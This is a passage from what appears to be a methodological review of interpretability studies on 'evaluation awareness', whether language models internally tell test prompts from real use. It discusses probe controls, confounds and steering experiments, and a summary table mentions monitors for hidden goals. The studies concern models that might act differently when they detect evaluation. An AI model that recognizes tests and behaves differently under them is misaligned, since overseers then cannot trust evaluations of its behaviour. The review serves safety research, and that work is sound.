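Noël therefore built control directions from the same prompts after randomly swapping the evaluation and deployment labels within each pair. These directions had no consistent connection to evaluation, but they reached 70% to 116% of Manek's published scores, depending on the model and prompt format. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190 above chance, while the controls averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. The controls can score this high because the method picks the best layer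 and ignores the sign of the direction. Noël concludes only that this score is weak evidence that models represent evaluation, and doesn't claim that they fail to.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) proposes a stratified dataset that crosses evaluation and deployment with benchmark and casual formats. A probe that detected only format would fail on casual evaluations and on deployment prompts formatted like benchmarks. However, standard evaluations come from benchmarks such as GSM8K, casual deployment prompts from ShareGPT, and casual evaluations from the opening turns of a dialogue dataset. A probe could therefore still separate these cells by topic or source. It also isn't obvious that a model would recognize the opening of a dialogue as an evaluation.

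### Representation and verbalization

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared what probes detect with the text models produce. They built directions for six models from 16 matched pairs of prompts, using phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer, every model's direction separated benchmark prompts from real user requests with an AUROC above 0.7.

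Random directions did worse, so the result depended on the specific direction used. The researchers argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate, because each matched pair has the same topic, style and length. But their test prompts differ in all of those respects, and a direction built from matched pairs can still respond to formality or question format. Noël's results also suggest that other wrappers could have produced quite different directions.

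The researchers then asked another language model to judge whether each response showed awareness of being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. Across all models and layers, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the judge's stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models its peak was no higher than the peak for random directions. Heidari and colleagues conclude that a model's internal representation of evaluation need not match what it says.

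The low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Every prompt in this comparison came from MASK, an honesty benchmark, so the probe could not benefit from distinguishing evaluations from ordinary use. Also, only 6.1% of responses from Olmo3-32B and 0.17% from Nemotron3-49B were flagged, meaning they received a score above 0. If the correlation was computed over individual responses, even a probe that ranked every flagged response above all the others would reach only about 0.41 on Olmo3-32B and about 0.07 on Nemotron3-49B. AUROC for flagged against unflagged responses, with a confidence interval, would have been easier to interpret.

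In three of the four models the researchers steered, pushing activations in the evaluation direction raised verbalized awareness by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. In the fourth, the effect was irregular and some settings produced empty responses. The direction can therefore influence what a model says, but it may not represent awareness of a test. The researchers built it from phrases about evaluators, so steering with it could just make models more likely to mention evaluators.

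### Controls used and confounds left open

| Study | Baseline or comparison | Balancing or stratification | Confound still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazei | Classifiers on prompt features | Pre-cutoff, obscure and post-cutoff questions analysed separately | Next-word probabilities; similar questions in training and test data |
| Jayabahu | None beyond the prescribed answer | Ally and rival trials; random letter codes | A copy of the bit stated in the prompt |
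| Ying and colleagues | None in the main comparison | Balanced true and false statements; matched sycophancy pairs | Whether the joint direction tracks truth or the user's expectation |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Monitors that read visible actions | Equal labels; controls for length and message count; the same denial from two models | Familiarity with the hidden goal |
| Noël | Word counts; directions with swapped labels | 36 crossed wrapper pairs around identical tasks | Format of the test prompts |
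| Heidari and colleagues | Random directions | Matched prompt pairs for building the direction | Other wrappers; topic, style and length of the test prompts |

Kazei and Hollinsworth's group used both a baseline and some form of stratification, but they compared separate scores. None of the comparisons in the table used a joint probe trained on both the baseline and the representation, as conditional probing requires. Training one would be fairly easy with Kazei's data. Its inputs could be the prompt features, the model's next-word probabilities and the hidden state, with similar questions kept in the same fold.
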